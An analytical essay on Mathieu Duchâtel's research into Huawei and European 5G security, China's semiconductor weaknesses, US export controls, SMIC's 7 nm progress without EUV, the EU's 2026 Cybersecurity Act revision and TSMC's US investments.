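# Mathieu Duchâtel on China's technology policy and US-China technology competition

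## From Chinese security to technology: Duchâtel's background and the Huawei 5G dispute, 2004 to 2020

Mathieu Duchâtel is a political scientist who directs international studies at Institut Montaigne, a think tank in Paris. He writes about China's effort to master advanced technology without depending on foreign suppliers, US attempts to slow that effort, and the choices Europe faces as a result. The US-China technology rivalry first drew wide attention in Europe through Huawei, the Chinese maker of telephone networks and smartphones. It has since spread to semiconductors and artificial intelligence.

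Duchâtel studied Chinese security policy before he turned to technology. According to Institut Montaigne, he earned a doctorate at Sciences Po in Paris and worked for Asia Centre, a French research institute, in Taipei from 2004 to 2007 and in Paris until 2011. He then represented the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) in Beijing until 2015 and was deputy director of the Asia and China programme at the European Council on Foreign Relations from 2015 to 2018. His publications from those years cover Xi Jinping's reform of the Chinese army, the protection of Chinese nationals and assets abroad, and China's maritime policy. He joined Institut Montaigne in January 2019 to run its Asia programme, when European governments were deciding which companies should build their 5G networks.

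Institut Montaigne is a nonprofit, founded in 2000 and funded entirely by private money, that drafts policy proposals for France and Europe. According to its report *L'Europe et la 5G* (2019), no contribution in 2019 exceeded 1.5% of its annual budget of 4.5 million euros, or about 67,500 euros. By 2021 the stated ceiling was 3%. *Europe and 5G* (2019), the English edition of Duchâtel's first technology report there, lists supporters including Cisco and two French groups with opposite stakes in the Huawei dispute. Orange used no Huawei equipment in its French mobile network, while Huawei had built nearly half of Bouygues Telecom's. Huawei, Ericsson and Nokia are not on the list.

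### How a chip is made, and how a government can withhold it

Huawei's phones and base stations run on chips that no country can make alone. In *The Weak Links in China's Drive for Semiconductors*, Duchâtel (2021) divides chipmaking into three stages and gives figures for 2019 and 2020.

Chip production starts with design. Many designers are "fabless", meaning they own no factory. They include Qualcomm, Broadcom and Nvidia in the United States, MediaTek in Taiwan, and HiSilicon, Huawei's chip subsidiary, in China. No company can design a modern chip without electronic design automation (EDA) software. Four suppliers held 90% of the EDA market. Three were American, and the fourth, Siemens EDA, was German-owned but relied on intellectual property that was still essentially American.

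The design then goes to a foundry, a company that manufactures chips for others by printing transistors on wafers, usually of silicon. Each process generation is called a node and named in nanometres (nm), with smaller numbers for more advanced chips. TSMC of Taiwan had about half of the world foundry market, and only Samsung could compete with it at the most advanced nodes. Europe's three large chipmakers, Infineon, NXP and STMicroelectronics, manufactured at 28 nm, a mature node with a good market in cars and industry. Foundries depend on a few toolmakers: Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA-Tencor in the United States, and ASML in the Netherlands. Only ASML sells machines for extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, the technique used to print the most advanced chips.

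The last stage is assembly, testing and packaging, where Taiwanese and Chinese firms lead. It needs less skill and capital than manufacturing, which is why companies began moving it to East Asia in the 1960s. It accounts for only about 6% of the chain's output. A few giants, including Intel and Samsung, do all three stages themselves.

A step with so few suppliers is a chokepoint because the suppliers, or their governments, can cut others off. Governments usually do this through export controls, which require a licence to sell certain technology abroad or to certain buyers. The US Commerce Department also keeps an Entity List of foreign organisations that may receive controlled goods only under licence. It added Huawei in May 2019. Duchâtel and his co-author judged such licences almost impossible to obtain in practice. The listing immediately affected suppliers outside the United States too,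 and the German company Infineon suspended deliveries to Huawei of products with American components. However, the department also issued temporary general licences, 90 days at a time, that let part of the trade continue.

### The Huawei report of 2019

Duchâtel wrote *Europe and 5G: the Huawei Case* with François Godement, the founder of Asia Centre and his former director at the European Council on Foreign Relations. The paper appeared in French in May 2019 and in English in June, and draws on interviews with company representatives and officials who asked to remain anonymous. Duchâtel and Godement expected 5G, the fifth generation of mobile networks, to connect factories, vehicles and medical equipment as well as phones. Because an attacker inside such a network could shut down a plant, they wanted governments to treat 5G as critical infrastructure and not to let price determine the choice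 of supplier.

The central claim is about the Chinese political system more than Huawei's equipment. Many of Huawei's critics relied on Article 7 of China's 2017 National Intelligence Law, which obliges organisations and citizens to assist intelligence work and keep it secret. Duchâtel and Godement thought this focus slightly misplaced, because a Chinese company's political obligations to the party-state go well beyond any statute. Huawei could not refuse an order to spy or sabotage, even if its managers wanted to. A European country that lets Huawei build its network thus gives the Chinese state a possible source of intelligence and a means of pressure in a crisis, whatever the company intends.

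They support this with the information they could find about Huawei. A trade union committee owns 99% of its holding company, and Chinese trade unions answer to the Communist Party. Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE received more than 30 billion dollars in preferential loans before 2011, mostly from a state policy bank.

Duchâtel and Godement admit that evidence of actual spying was much thinner. Their most striking case is the African Union, whose headquarters in Addis Ababa had bought nearly all its computer systems from Huawei. Every night from 2012 to 2017, between midnight and two, the collected data went to an unknown server in Shanghai. They find it inconceivable that Huawei failed to notice for five years. That is an inference, and the case involved servers and data storage, not a mobile network. The British centre that examines Huawei's products under the supervision of the security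 services had found several hundred vulnerabilities, but Duchâtel and Godement thought careless engineering might explain them. They knew of one public report of spying through Huawei's network equipment itself, which came from Australia and had little documentation. Most known Chinese industrial espionage had used phishing, human error and software flaws, which work regardless of who built the network.

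Huawei admitted that its software was weak and announced 2 billion dollars to improve its software engineering, but it denied that it would spy for the Chinese state. Its founder, Ren Zhengfei, declared that he would refuse to use the company's equipment for spying even if Xi Jinping ordered it. The company's lawyers pointed to the protection of businesses in Chinese law and to article 40 of the constitution, on privacy. Its Party secretary maintained that Party cells inside the firm looked after staff welfare and ethics and kept out of management. Duchâtel and Godement answer that article 40 makes an exception for national security, that Chinese courts are subordinate to the executive and the executive to the Party, and that several heads of large Chinese companies had recently disappeared from view. This is persuasive as a reply to Ren, but it also means that Huawei could do nothing to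 clear itself, since Duchâtel and Godement write that the company cannot possibly demonstrate that it has no close links with the party-state. A Chinese supplier with flawless software would fail the same test. One can defend such a rule for critical infrastructure, where proof of sabotage would come too late to be of use, but it is based mainly on the supplier's home country and not on Huawei's conduct.

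*Europe and 5G* (2019) does not call for a ban on Huawei. In its online summary, Duchâtel, Godement and Lenoir wrote that excluding the company altogether was "not legally justified" and that Europe had no unified way of deciding on it. According to the press release for Duchâtel and Godement's *L'Europe et la 5G*, neither French nor EU rules then allowed a government to exclude a company by name outside a narrow sanctions framework. France had chosen instead to regulate through administrative measures to protect sensitive data, but Duchâtel and Godement doubted that this would be enough. They also complained that the noise around Huawei had made people forget the alternatives. By the spring of 2019, Ericsson of Sweden had signed 18 public 5G contracts and Nokia of Finland had signed 30.

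Their four recommendations follow from this. Governments should treat 5G as infrastructure on which European sovereignty depends. They should apply a precautionary principle, keeping Huawei out of risky parts of the network and never relying on a single supplier, though Huawei could remain "a useful spur to competition" in some places. They should spend more on network defence, especially in member states with few specialists, and support European manufacturers through standards, research funding and protection from takeovers. The precautionary principle is the hardest to apply because the authors do not specify which parts of a network count as risky.

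### From spying to supply

In *Huawei's 5G Supply Chain*, published in October 2019, Duchâtel next examined how far Huawei itself depended on others. He described how the company was replacing its American suppliers, from which it had bought $11 billion of goods in 2018. Taiwan was the main beneficiary, and a Taiwanese newspaper had just reported that HiSilicon had overtaken Apple as TSMC's largest customer. Huawei's weak spot was the field-programmable gate array, a reprogrammable chip that base stations need and that Huawei bought from only two companies, both American. Huawei planned to switch to custom chips from TSMC. Duchâtel concluded that US controls, as then designed and with their exemptions, would do little to weaken Huawei's network business and would hurt its smartphone business more.

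Duchâtel's forecast about network equipment was right, at least for a while. *How Huawei Weathered the Storm*, a paper from the Brussels trade policy think tank ECIPE, confirms that Huawei was making 5G base stations without US parts by the end of 2019 and had placed enormous orders for a 7 nm chip that it designed and TSMC manufactured. But the forecast held only as long as TSMC was free to sell to Huawei. Duchâtel had seen this too, and wrote that TSMC would side with the United States if forced to choose. The US government later exploited Huawei's dependence on TSMC in its campaign to cut the company off from chips.

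By January 2020 the emphasis had moved away from espionage. In *Europeans Struggle to Mitigate 5G Risks*, Duchâtel and Godement (2020) reviewed new British plans and the European Commission's "toolbox" of recommended security measures for member states. They found that the published threat assessments agreed that sabotage and denial of supply were worse dangers than spying. They now included US policy among the risks, since tougher sanctions might leave Huawei unable to serve its European customers. This seems slightly at odds with the October forecast, but the two are consistent if one expects the controls to tighten, as Duchâtel and Godement did.

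They doubted that partial restrictions would be enough. Britain proposed to cap high-risk suppliers at 35% of the network (six months later it chose a ban instead) and to keep them away from sensitive sites. But an area that isn't sensitive today may later house a military or high-tech facility. Many engineers also expected the distinction between the core of a network, which routes traffic, and its edge, where the antennas are, to disappear as 5G matured and more of its functions moved into software. Each software update would then be an opportunity to introduce a weakness. Spreading orders among several suppliers changed little in France, where Huawei had already built 47.5% of Bouygues Telecom's network and 52% of SFR's. They end the article by asking what would happen to Europe in a US-China crisis if Chinese technology ran a quarter or a third of its telecoms infrastructure by 2025.

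*Japan's 5G* (2020), which Duchâtel published a month later, described how Japan had enforced a de facto ban on Huawei without calling it one. In April 2019 the government gave the country's four operators their 5G frequencies free of charge, on condition that they invest a minimum amount and manage the security of their equipment supply. Only SoftBank had Huawei equipment in its 4G network, and it announced in December 2019 that it would remove it. China complained publicly once, in December 2018, and relations between the two countries continued to improve. Duchâtel's lesson for Europe was that a fast and firm decision leaves little room for intimidation. Speed surely helped, but he also reports that Japan had little Huawei equipment to remove, operators that had not just paid billions at auction, and two manufacturers of its own, NEC and Fujitsu. The French operators Bouygues and SFR could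 not have moved as quickly without spending more than they would have liked.

### The operators' costs and the EU rules of 2026

Price was the strongest argument for Huawei in Europe, where operators earned little per customer and spent heavily on frequencies. In their 2019 report, Duchâtel and Godement acknowledged that Huawei was the cheapest supplier and that its equipment worked well with older networks. But they argued that its low prices handicapped Ericsson and Nokia, and that in China, where Huawei dominated, it could charge 25% more than Ericsson.

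Operators rejoined the debate when the Commission proposed to make its advice compulsory. A draft revision of the EU Cybersecurity Act, which the Commission presented on 20 January 2026, would require operators to phase out components from high-risk suppliers in the key assets of their 5G networks, according to Cullen International's *Revised Cybersecurity Act CSA2* (2026). For mobile networks, they would have at most 36 months after the list of these suppliers is published, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission proposes Cybersecurity Act 2*. The Commission would set the timetable for fixed and satellite networks later.

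In May the industry's two associations, Connect Europe and GSMA Europe, objected in their *joint views on the CSA2 proposal* (2026) that the supply-chain rules went far beyond what was necessary and would impose unprecedented financial burdens. Connect Europe wants governments to reimburse the costs, which would bring Europe closer to Japan, where the state in effect paid for security by giving up auction revenue. The GSMA, which represents mobile operators, adds that not all equipment is equally sensitive. This contradicts the engineers whom Duchâtel and Godement cited in 2020. If the edge of the network is as exposed as the core, operators have far more equipment to replace, at much greater cost. In October the heads of 17 European operators warned that removing equipment could drain the money for 5G and 6G. China's official Science and Technology Daily reported their warning in *Cybersecurity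 Rules Shouldn't Undermine Europe's 5G, 6G Buildout* (2026).

China also objected to the draft at the World Trade Organization in June, calling on the EU to delete or substantially amend the passages on "countries of cybersecurity concern" and high-risk suppliers, according to Global Times' *China raises grave concerns over EU's proposed laws at WTO meeting* (2026).

EU governments have since softened the text. By September they wanted a more flexible deadline based on the level of risk and the available alternatives, according to Telecompaper's *EU states call for flexible deadline to remove risky suppliers*. At the end of November they dropped the power to designate whole countries as cyber risks because they feared Chinese economic retaliation, according to a Politico report that Kitson (2026) summarises in *EU withdraws plan to designate countries such as China*. China could still apply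 this kind of trade pressure if Europe removed all its Huawei antennas. Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, criticised the retreat and suggested that declining to name adversaries could reduce the EU's influence. Duchâtel's example of Japan suggests otherwise, because Japan excluded Huawei without naming an adversary.

Despite the retreat, regulators could still ban or remove companies' equipment after assessing each company individually. Le Monde Informatique's *Cybersecurity Act* (2026) notes that Huawei remains exposed to exclusion from critical infrastructure. In early December 2026 the regulation was still a draft.

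## The 2021 report on the weak links in China's semiconductor industry

In September 2020, the month US rules ended TSMC's chip deliveries to Huawei, Duchâtel began research in Europe and Taiwan on how much China's chip industry depended on foreign suppliers. Institut Montaigne (2021) published the resulting report, *The Weak Links in China's Drive for Semiconductors*, on 14 January 2021, six days before Joe Biden became president.

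Duchâtel interviewed industry analysts in Taipei, officials who handle export controls, defence and industrial policy, and companies including ASML, STMicroelectronics, Siemens EDA and Thales. For information on China, he used government plans, brokers' reports and the business press, much of it in Chinese. He rarely attributes a statement to a particular interviewee, so readers can check his published figures but not what the companies told him. Some of these companies also stood to benefit from his recommendations, which include public support for ASML's suppliers and for European EDA software. Siemens was also a corporate member of Institut Montaigne.

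### Targets and output

China imported $304 billion worth of chips in 2019, more than it spent on foreign oil. In 2015, its government had launched Made in China 2025, an industrial plan for ten high-technology sectors, under which domestic production was to cover 40% of the country's chip consumption by 2020 and 70% by 2025. The share in 2019 was 15.7%, according to figures that Duchâtel took from the market research firm IC Insights. This overstates the share made by Chinese companies, because it counts every chip made in China, where three of the four largest manufacturers were the foreign companies SK Hynix, Samsung and Intel. *China's Chip Industry*, a note that the US research firm Rhodium Group published in the same year as Duchâtel's report, gives a similar share and cites an IC Insights forecast of only 19.4% for 2025.

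Duchâtel thought no other Chinese industry had such a wide gap between its official goals and its technology. SMIC, China's leading foundry and the fifth largest in the world, had introduced a 14 nm process in 2019, six years after TSMC and Samsung. The process's yield, the share of usable chips on each wafer, was still too low for mass production in early 2021. In the first quarter of 2020, 14 nm chips brought in 1.3% of SMIC's revenue, while the much older 55 and 65 nm processes brought in 32.6%.

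China did better in chip design, packaging and, increasingly, memory. Changxin Memory Technologies (CXMT), founded in 2016 with money from Anhui province, acquired most of the patents and other intellectual property of Qimonda, a bankrupt German memory maker, and hired one of its former vice presidents. By August 2020 it was selling its own memory chips. Duchâtel thought the company next had to find more customers and move upmarket.

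### People and money

EDA software was a more serious weakness, since even mature chips depend on it. About 1,500 Chinese nationals developed such software in 2020, but fewer than 300 worked for Chinese companies. Most of the others worked for the market leaders, Cadence, Synopsys and Siemens EDA. Synopsys alone employed 5,000 EDA developers. China's largest supplier, Empyrean, could meet perhaps a third of the industry's needs. When asked whether Empyrean could replace Huawei's foreign suppliers, a company representative compared its products to cars and Huawei's needs to airplanes or even rockets.

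More engineers would solve only part of the problem. The best foundries develop each new process together with the best EDA companies, and a supplier with mainly Chinese customers is not involved in that work. Its tools then fall further behind, which gives foreign designers even less reason to buy them.

A Chinese ministry estimated in 2018 that the whole industry was short of 200,000 to 300,000 people. Chinese companies had already hired more than 3,000 engineers from Taiwan, often at two or three times their previous pay. Jackson Hu, a former chief executive of the Taiwanese foundry UMC, told Duchâtel that this would not be enough, because manufacturing is so specialised that a Chinese company would need entire teams.

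Money was less of a problem. Industry leaders put China's national and provincial support for the sector at about $150 billion by 2020. The best-known source is the Big Fund, a state investment fund set up in 2014. Duchâtel writes that it raised $51 billion in its first round, but *Lessons for Europe from China's quest for semiconductor self-reliance* (2022), from the Brussels economics think tank Bruegel, gives $21 billion. By one broker's count, the fund put 47.8% of its first investments into manufacturing and only 1.2% into equipment and 1.4% into materials. Another broker puts equipment, materials and software together at 6%. On either count, the fund invested least in the parts of the chain where foreign governments could most easily cut China off. Analysts in Taipei told Duchâtel that it had begun to correct this in its second round.

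The Wuhan Hongxin factory shows how badly some of the money was spent. The project started in 2018 and was supposed to make 14 and 7 nm chips and eventually 3 nm chips, which no one was then producing. Hongxin hired Chiang Shang-yi, a former right-hand man of TSMC's founder, as chief executive. The city government falsely announced that the company had imported China's first EUV machine. After a dispute over land and a shortage of funds, the district government took over the assets in 2020. More than $2.1 billion had gone into the project, and Chiang called his time there a nightmare.

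Duchâtel presents Hongxin as a case of local political ambition obstructed by bureaucracy. Rhodium Group calls it a fraud and blames the incentives of local officials, who must spend on national priorities but lack the knowledge to vet the companies asking for money. Rhodium's explanation seems better, since easier land permits would not have made Hongxin a 3 nm manufacturer. China's planning agency made a similar complaint in October 2020, criticising companies for blindly starting chip projects without experience or staff. Soon afterwards Tsinghua Unigroup, a state-owned chip group that had once bid $23 billion for the American memory maker Micron, defaulted on its bonds.

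Duchâtel expected three weaknesses to last: foreign barriers to technology, a shortage of skilled people, and a system that allocates money badly and makes too little use of China's huge market. He still allowed for some success, since a system that tolerates waste can produce winners. He considered the foreign barriers decisive because Chinese policy could influence them least.

### How the United States cut Huawei off

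Duchâtel divides the US campaign against Huawei's chip supply into three stages. The first was the Entity List decision of May 2019, which came with temporary exemptions and which he calls "harsh but not excessively brutal". Huawei lost updates to Google's Android system. This mattered little in China, where Google's services are blocked anyway, but it mattered a lot abroad.

In May 2020 the Commerce Department extended its rules to chips made outside the United States. A foundry that used American software or equipment now needed a licence to manufacture Huawei's designs. TSMC used such tools, so it stopped accepting Huawei's orders and ended deliveries that September. In the third stage, in August 2020, the department let the temporary licences lapse. It also required a licence for any transaction involving US technology in which Huawei or a listed affiliate was the buyer, an intermediary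 or the final user, so Huawei could no longer avoid the May rule by going through another company.

HiSilicon thus lost the manufacturer of its Kirin smartphone processors, and Huawei lost the source of the main chip in its 5G base stations. Duchâtel had thought Huawei's network business fairly safe in 2019, but he now described it as extremely vulnerable. Britain and Sweden decided to phase out Huawei's equipment, arguing that sanctions had made it doubtful whether the company could build and maintain a network. The chip controls had brought about a phase-out that months of US diplomacy had not. They also cost American suppliers money, and Broadcom put its own loss at $2 billion for 2019.

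### The military argument

The United States then extended its measures from Huawei to companies with suspected links to the Chinese army. From June 2020, exporters needed a licence for a wide range of goods if the buyer in China was a military end-user or intended a military use. In December, the Defense Department added SMIC to its list of Chinese military companies. SMIC denies making chips for the Chinese military. Washington had pressed the Dutch government since early 2019 to stop ASML from selling SMIC an EUV machine, and the export licence was still pending two years later. Duchâtel inferred that the United States wanted to keep Chinese foundries from reaching 7 nm, although no US official had clearly said so.

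Military-civil fusion is behind these measures. It is Xi Jinping's policy of making civilian technology and industry serve the armed forces, and the reverse. The Strategy Bridge's *In Military-Civil Fusion, China is Learning Lessons from the United States* points out that American writers often confuse it with the older policy of civil-military integration, partly because official Chinese translations do too. Duchâtel also uses the older name in 2021. The policy makes it very hard for an export official to know whether a civilian customer will pass a product on to the army.

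Duchâtel acknowledges that the case for withholding the most advanced technology is less obvious. Armed forces buy only about 1% of the world's chips. Weapons need reliable chips more than small ones and mostly use mature nodes, from 28 nm up to 350 nm. China's BeiDou satellite navigation system uses a 28 nm chip made in China. EUV machines are used to make chips for smartphones and data centres. Duchâtel still wanted to keep them from China because they would raise the general level of technology available to its arms industry, and because future weapons will depend more on advanced computing. That may well be true, but the same reasoning applies to almost any advanced technology, so it does little to help officials decide where controls should stop.

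His European examples are more specific and involve two companies that worked nowhere near 7 nm. In 2015 the Chinese navigation company NavTech, with help from the Big Fund, bought Silex, a Swedish maker of microscopic sensors, and built a factory in Beijing with Silex's technology. NavTech's products have uses in aviation, space and weapons. In 2008 a Chinese state railway group bought Dynex, a British specialist in high-power chips, and the Chinese navy has reportedly used Dynex technology to develop a railgun and aircraft catapults.

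Duchâtel wanted broader controls all the same because of his view of Chinese strategy. In *China's Two Birthday Wishes* (2019), his commentary on the military parade for the 70th anniversary of the People's Republic, he quoted a warning in a Chinese defence white paper about a "growing technological generation gap". Chinese strategists hoped to overcome their country's inferiority through "disruptive innovation", meaning technologies such as artificial intelligence or hypersonic weapons that could quickly change the military balance. Duchâtel asked how China, which was already intimidating Taiwan from a position of weakness, would behave as an equal. By 2021 he believed that China had become more aggressive because its leaders saw the gap with the United States closing, and that allied countries should therefore keep the gap open in the interest of international security.

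### Five recommendations to Europe

Duchâtel saw several dangers for Europe. Its chipmakers could lose their Chinese customers, competitors could take the business that European controls forbade, and Europe might not get enough chips from the advanced foundries in Taiwan and South Korea. He considered self-reliance "not an option" for Europe and thought it would be cheaper and more realistic to make other countries depend on European products.

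His first recommendation was therefore to concentrate public support on the products and technologies that others already needed from Europe: EUV lithography, EDA software, chips for cars, microcontrollers and low-power technologies. ASML's smaller suppliers might need help as ASML increased production. Chips for cars were important because carmakers use mature chips, which he expected to remain outside the controls. In 2019 China accounted for 26.9% of Infineon's sales and 36.5% of NXP's.

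He also wanted governments to prioritize research, including work on gallium nitride and silicon carbide, two possible alternatives to silicon. Third, he proposed a conference in 2021 on whether to build an advanced foundry in the EU. Thierry Breton, the European commissioner responsible for industry, wanted Europe to make 2 to 3 nm chips and reach 20% of world manufacturing capacity by value. Duchâtel was cautious. The customers for such chips were mostly in the United States and East Asia, a 5 nm factory would cost at least $12 billion, and most companies he consulted thought Europe would do better to attract TSMC or Samsung than to upgrade its own manufacturers. But a factory would bring skilled jobs, suppliers and a European source of chips for the armed forces, so he left the decision open.

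The remaining two recommendations concern technology transfer. Europe should tighten its controls on military end-users in China and also examine company takeovers and joint research, which export licences do not cover well. The Belgian research centre IMEC, for example, had helped develop SMIC's 14 nm process in a joint venture with Huawei and Qualcomm. Europe should also agree on a common approach with the United States. Many European companies suspected that Washington used its controls to help American competitors, and Duchâtel wanted the Biden administration to publish clear criteria for granting licences.

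Bruegel reached a similar conclusion in November 2022, advising the EU to concentrate on design and research instead of self-reliance. It was more sceptical than Duchâtel about factories, where Chinese companies had lost the most money.

A weakness of Duchâtel's plan is that Europe did not fully control the technologies he wanted others to depend on. Siemens EDA depended on American intellectual property, and the United States had held up ASML's sale to SMIC. Dependence on these products therefore gave Washington at least as much leverage as it gave Brussels. Duchâtel proposed developing European intellectual property in EDA, but that would take years.

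### Seven nanometres without EUV

Duchâtel predicted that Chinese foundries would "not be able to develop 7 nm nodes" if export controls denied them ASML's EUV machines. SMIC proved this wrong within two years. The research firm SemiAnalysis reported the first shipments of SMIC's 7 nm chips in 2022, according to its own *Is SMIC N+3's Metal Pitch Smaller than Intel 18A's?* (STEEL Team, Ahmad and Wagner, 2026). In 2023 Huawei released a phone with the Kirin 9000S, made on an improved version of the process called N+2. SMIC is now on its third generation, N+3, still without EUV. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* (2025) identified that process in Huawei's Kirin 9030.

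The prediction was already doubtful when Duchâtel made it. TSMC had made 7 nm chips without EUV in its N7 process, and first used EUV in an improved version, N7+. SMIC's N+2 is said to be a close copy of N7, according to heise online's *China further improves its 7-nanometer technology*. Duchâtel had treated EUV as necessary for 7 nm production, when it only makes it easier. Others made the same mistake. Rhodium Group called EUV critical for chips of 7 nm and below, and Bruegel still described Chinese manufacturing as confined to mature technologies in November 2022, after the first 7 nm chips had shipped.

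SMIC uses deep-ultraviolet (DUV) lithography, an older technique that cannot print such fine lines in one pass, so it prints a coarser pattern and multiplies the lines through further processing. STEEL Team and colleagues cut through a Kirin 9030 and measured the fins, the thin ridges of silicon that form its transistors. They infer that SMIC first prints lines 128 nm apart and then turns each into four, spaced about 32 nm apart. The chip holds about 113.4 million transistors per square millimetre, against 107.7 million for TSMC's N6, which uses extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography, according to Tom's Hardware's *SMIC's third-gen 7nm node shows smaller metal pitch than Intel 18A*.

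These extra steps are expensive. Each must align precisely with the others, and yield can collapse suddenly as errors add up, as Tom's Hardware explained in an earlier article on the chip. None of these analyses gives a yield figure for N+3, so its real cost remains unknown. The Kirin 9030 Pro's performance is easier to judge. It is about as fast as the best Android phones of three years earlier. Its fastest processor core uses 4.5 watts, while STEEL Team and colleagues found that Apple's low-power core scores 20% higher on a standard integer test while using 1 watt.

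Production volumes are also small. In February 2026 China was producing fewer than 20,000 wafers at 7 nm or better and wanted to reach 100,000 within one to two years, according to a Nikkei report summarised in TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026). TrendForce also reported that SMIC alone had a total capacity equal to 1.059 million 8-inch wafers a month at the end of 2025. Even if the 20,000 are monthly and are larger 12-inch wafers, they would equal only about 4% of SMIC's capacity. Hua Hong, China's second foundry, had not got past 65 nm when Duchâtel wrote. It can now reportedly make 7 nm chips, but heise online's *China's #2 chipmaker reportedly starts 7nm production* gives a forecast of only several thousand wafers a month by the end of 2026.

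Duchâtel's broader forecast, that China would struggle to lead at 7 nm and below, has therefore held up much better than his forecast about EUV. TechInsights found N+3 well behind the 5 nm processes that TSMC and Samsung already had in 2020. Manufacturing now limits China more than design does. Liang and Li (2026), in *China's AI chip race leaves 15 chipmakers chasing SMIC's 7nm capacity*, see SMIC's output as a more immediate constraint on Chinese AI chips than chip design. There are still signs of the EDA problem. TSMC offers designers both compact and high-performance versions of the basic circuits in N6, but STEEL Team and colleagues found only one version in the Kirin 9030. They attribute this to SMIC's smaller customer base and China's more limited design software.

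CXMT has since found the better customers that Duchâtel thought it needed. Its memory chips are in some of Huawei's most expensive phones, alongside Samsung's.

China's failure to profit from its own market is now the most outdated part of the report's diagnosis. SMIC made 59% of its sales in China in 2019. In the third quarter of 2026 the share was 90.8%, and its quarterly revenue of $3.19 billion exceeded its revenue for all of 2019, according to figures in Ma (2026), in *SMIC's Q3 net profit more than doubles as domestic chip substitution accelerates*, an article for the state-run Global Times. In the previous quarter SMIC had used 93.7% of its capacity and told customers to expect higher prices. James (2026), in *SMIC posts record $3B quarter and hikes wafer prices*, attributes this partly to US sanctions, which left Chinese AI companies with few alternatives. Hsiao (2026), in *China's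 foundries have won the mature-node argument, not the self-sufficiency one*, adds that Chinese foundries now make money on mature chips but remain behind in lithography, precision measurement and the most advanced processes.

Duchâtel correctly expected foreign controls to hold the industry back, but he did not foresee how much business they would also bring to Chinese chipmakers. Industry observers told Ma that Chinese buyers would keep switching to domestic chips whether Washington tightened its controls or relaxed them. Global Times has an obvious interest in that message, but SMIC's sales support it. If the observers are right, Europe will find it harder to keep China dependent on European mature chips, including car chips, which Duchâtel had counted on as a source of growth.

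## Export controls, China's AI chips and Taiwan, 2022 to 2026

The United States was soon restricting much more than sales to Huawei and SMIC. In *Great Power Chokepoints*, Duchâtel (2022) reviewed US policy on lithography, EDA software and AI chips, the processors used to train and run AI models. He found that, since before Trump's first term, Washington had wanted to stay two to three generations ahead of China in chip design and manufacturing and to keep advanced chips away from the Chinese military. Its methods and sense of urgency had changed. AI chips were now a priority because they power the supercomputers on which armed forces run simulations and design weapons. Duchâtel thought it would be ironic if China bought American-designed chips and used them to challenge American superiority in military planning.

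Chinese officials describe their policy as "assaulting the fortress" of core technologies, which means seeking breakthroughs through foreign access or domestic innovation. Duchâtel concluded that China would not overcome the chokepoints if governments strictly enforced the controls. He thought sudden breakthroughs in the restricted technologies were unlikely in the medium term, but possible in new materials and in heterogeneous integration, which combines different chips in one package. Know-how that moves through education, joint research and hiring would be the hardest to control.

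Duchâtel's forecast about new materials was right. *A New Economic Security Consensus?* (Duchâtel and Sel, 2026) put China's share of world capacity for silicon carbide and gallium nitride components at 30% in September 2025. By then, Chinese competition had forced Wolfspeed, a leading American manufacturer, into bankruptcy proceedings. His forecast about chokepoints is harder to judge, because anyone can blame a failure on weak enforcement.

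In October 2022, the month after Duchâtel's note, the Biden administration restricted exports to China of certain advanced chips, computers containing them and the equipment to make them. One aim was to impair Chinese AI and supercomputing, according to *The Limits of Chip Export Controls in Meeting the China Challenge*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington.

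### Taiwan's cards

Most of the chips that the United States wanted to keep from China were made in Taiwan. This gave Washington a reason to protect the island, but also to want the factories in the United States. On 3 March 2025, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, stood beside Trump and announced that the company would invest $100 billion in Arizona, on top of $65 billion already under way. The new money was for three factories, two advanced packaging sites and a research centre.

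Many Taiwanese call TSMC the "sacred mountain that protects the country", and President Lai Ching-te calls it a "silicon shield". The opposition claimed that TSMC had not consulted the government and warned that Taiwan was gradually losing its technological edge.

Duchâtel (2025), in *TSMC, Taiwan and the Trump Administration*, argued that Taipei had probably coordinated the plan. Since the early 2000s, the government had required Taiwanese chipmakers to keep their production abroad two generations behind their production in Taiwan. In January 2025, the month Trump returned to office, the economics ministry authorised TSMC to make 2 nm chips in Arizona, and the minister dismissed the earlier policy as "old rules". Any joint venture involving TSMC still needed government approval. When Lai and Wei later held a joint press conference, National Security Council officials attended, but the economics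 and foreign ministers did not. Duchâtel inferred that the presidential office had handled the matter itself.

The January decision is his best evidence, since it shows that the government removed a legal obstacle before the announcement. But a government can approve a plan it did not design, and attendance at a press conference held afterwards proves little. TSMC's own explanation was that it builds where its customers want it to, provided they pay the extra cost, which Wei put at 20 to 30% for 4 nm chips made in the United States.

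Duchâtel thought Taiwan was trying to keep the initiative. Trump had just told Ukraine's president that he did not "have the cards" and had suspended military aid to Ukraine. If Taiwan hoped to reassure people at home by acting early, it failed. TSMC's shares fell 4.19% on the day of the announcement.

Duchâtel's argument that Taiwan still held "strong cards" depends mainly on how long factories take to build. TSMC announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020 and began volume production there in late 2024. It planned to open the second, for 3 nm chips, in 2028 and the third, for 2 nm chips, by the end of the decade. Duchâtel estimated that even if TSMC completed all its American projects, only 20% of its advanced capacity would be in the United States by 2030. He does not explain how he arrived at the figure.

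Meanwhile, production of 2 nm chips was starting at three sites in Taiwan, and order books were full. Nvidia and Apple would therefore still depend on Taiwan in 2028, the last full year of Trump's term, whatever tariffs Washington imposed. American customers would have to pay those tariffs, although some in Taiwan feared that these customers would jointly press TSMC to lower its margins. Duchâtel was less sure about the research centre, which Taiwanese business media saw as a way for American companies to catch up in manufacturing. He called the trend worrying but said its scale was uncertain.

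Duchâtel also thought American hostility to China gave Taiwan leverage. In an interview reported in Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan retains leverage due to U.S. stance on China*, he said that Taiwan's democracy counted for little in Trump's "America First" policy, but that Washington's measures on investment and semiconductors still treated China as an opponent.

The sums have since grown. Under a trade agreement that Duchâtel and Sel describe, Taiwan commits $250 billion in corporate investment and another $250 billion in government-backed credit guarantees to chip production in the United States. In return, Taiwan gets tariff exemptions in proportion to the capacity built. Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary, wants the United States to have 40% of leading-edge chip manufacturing by 2028.

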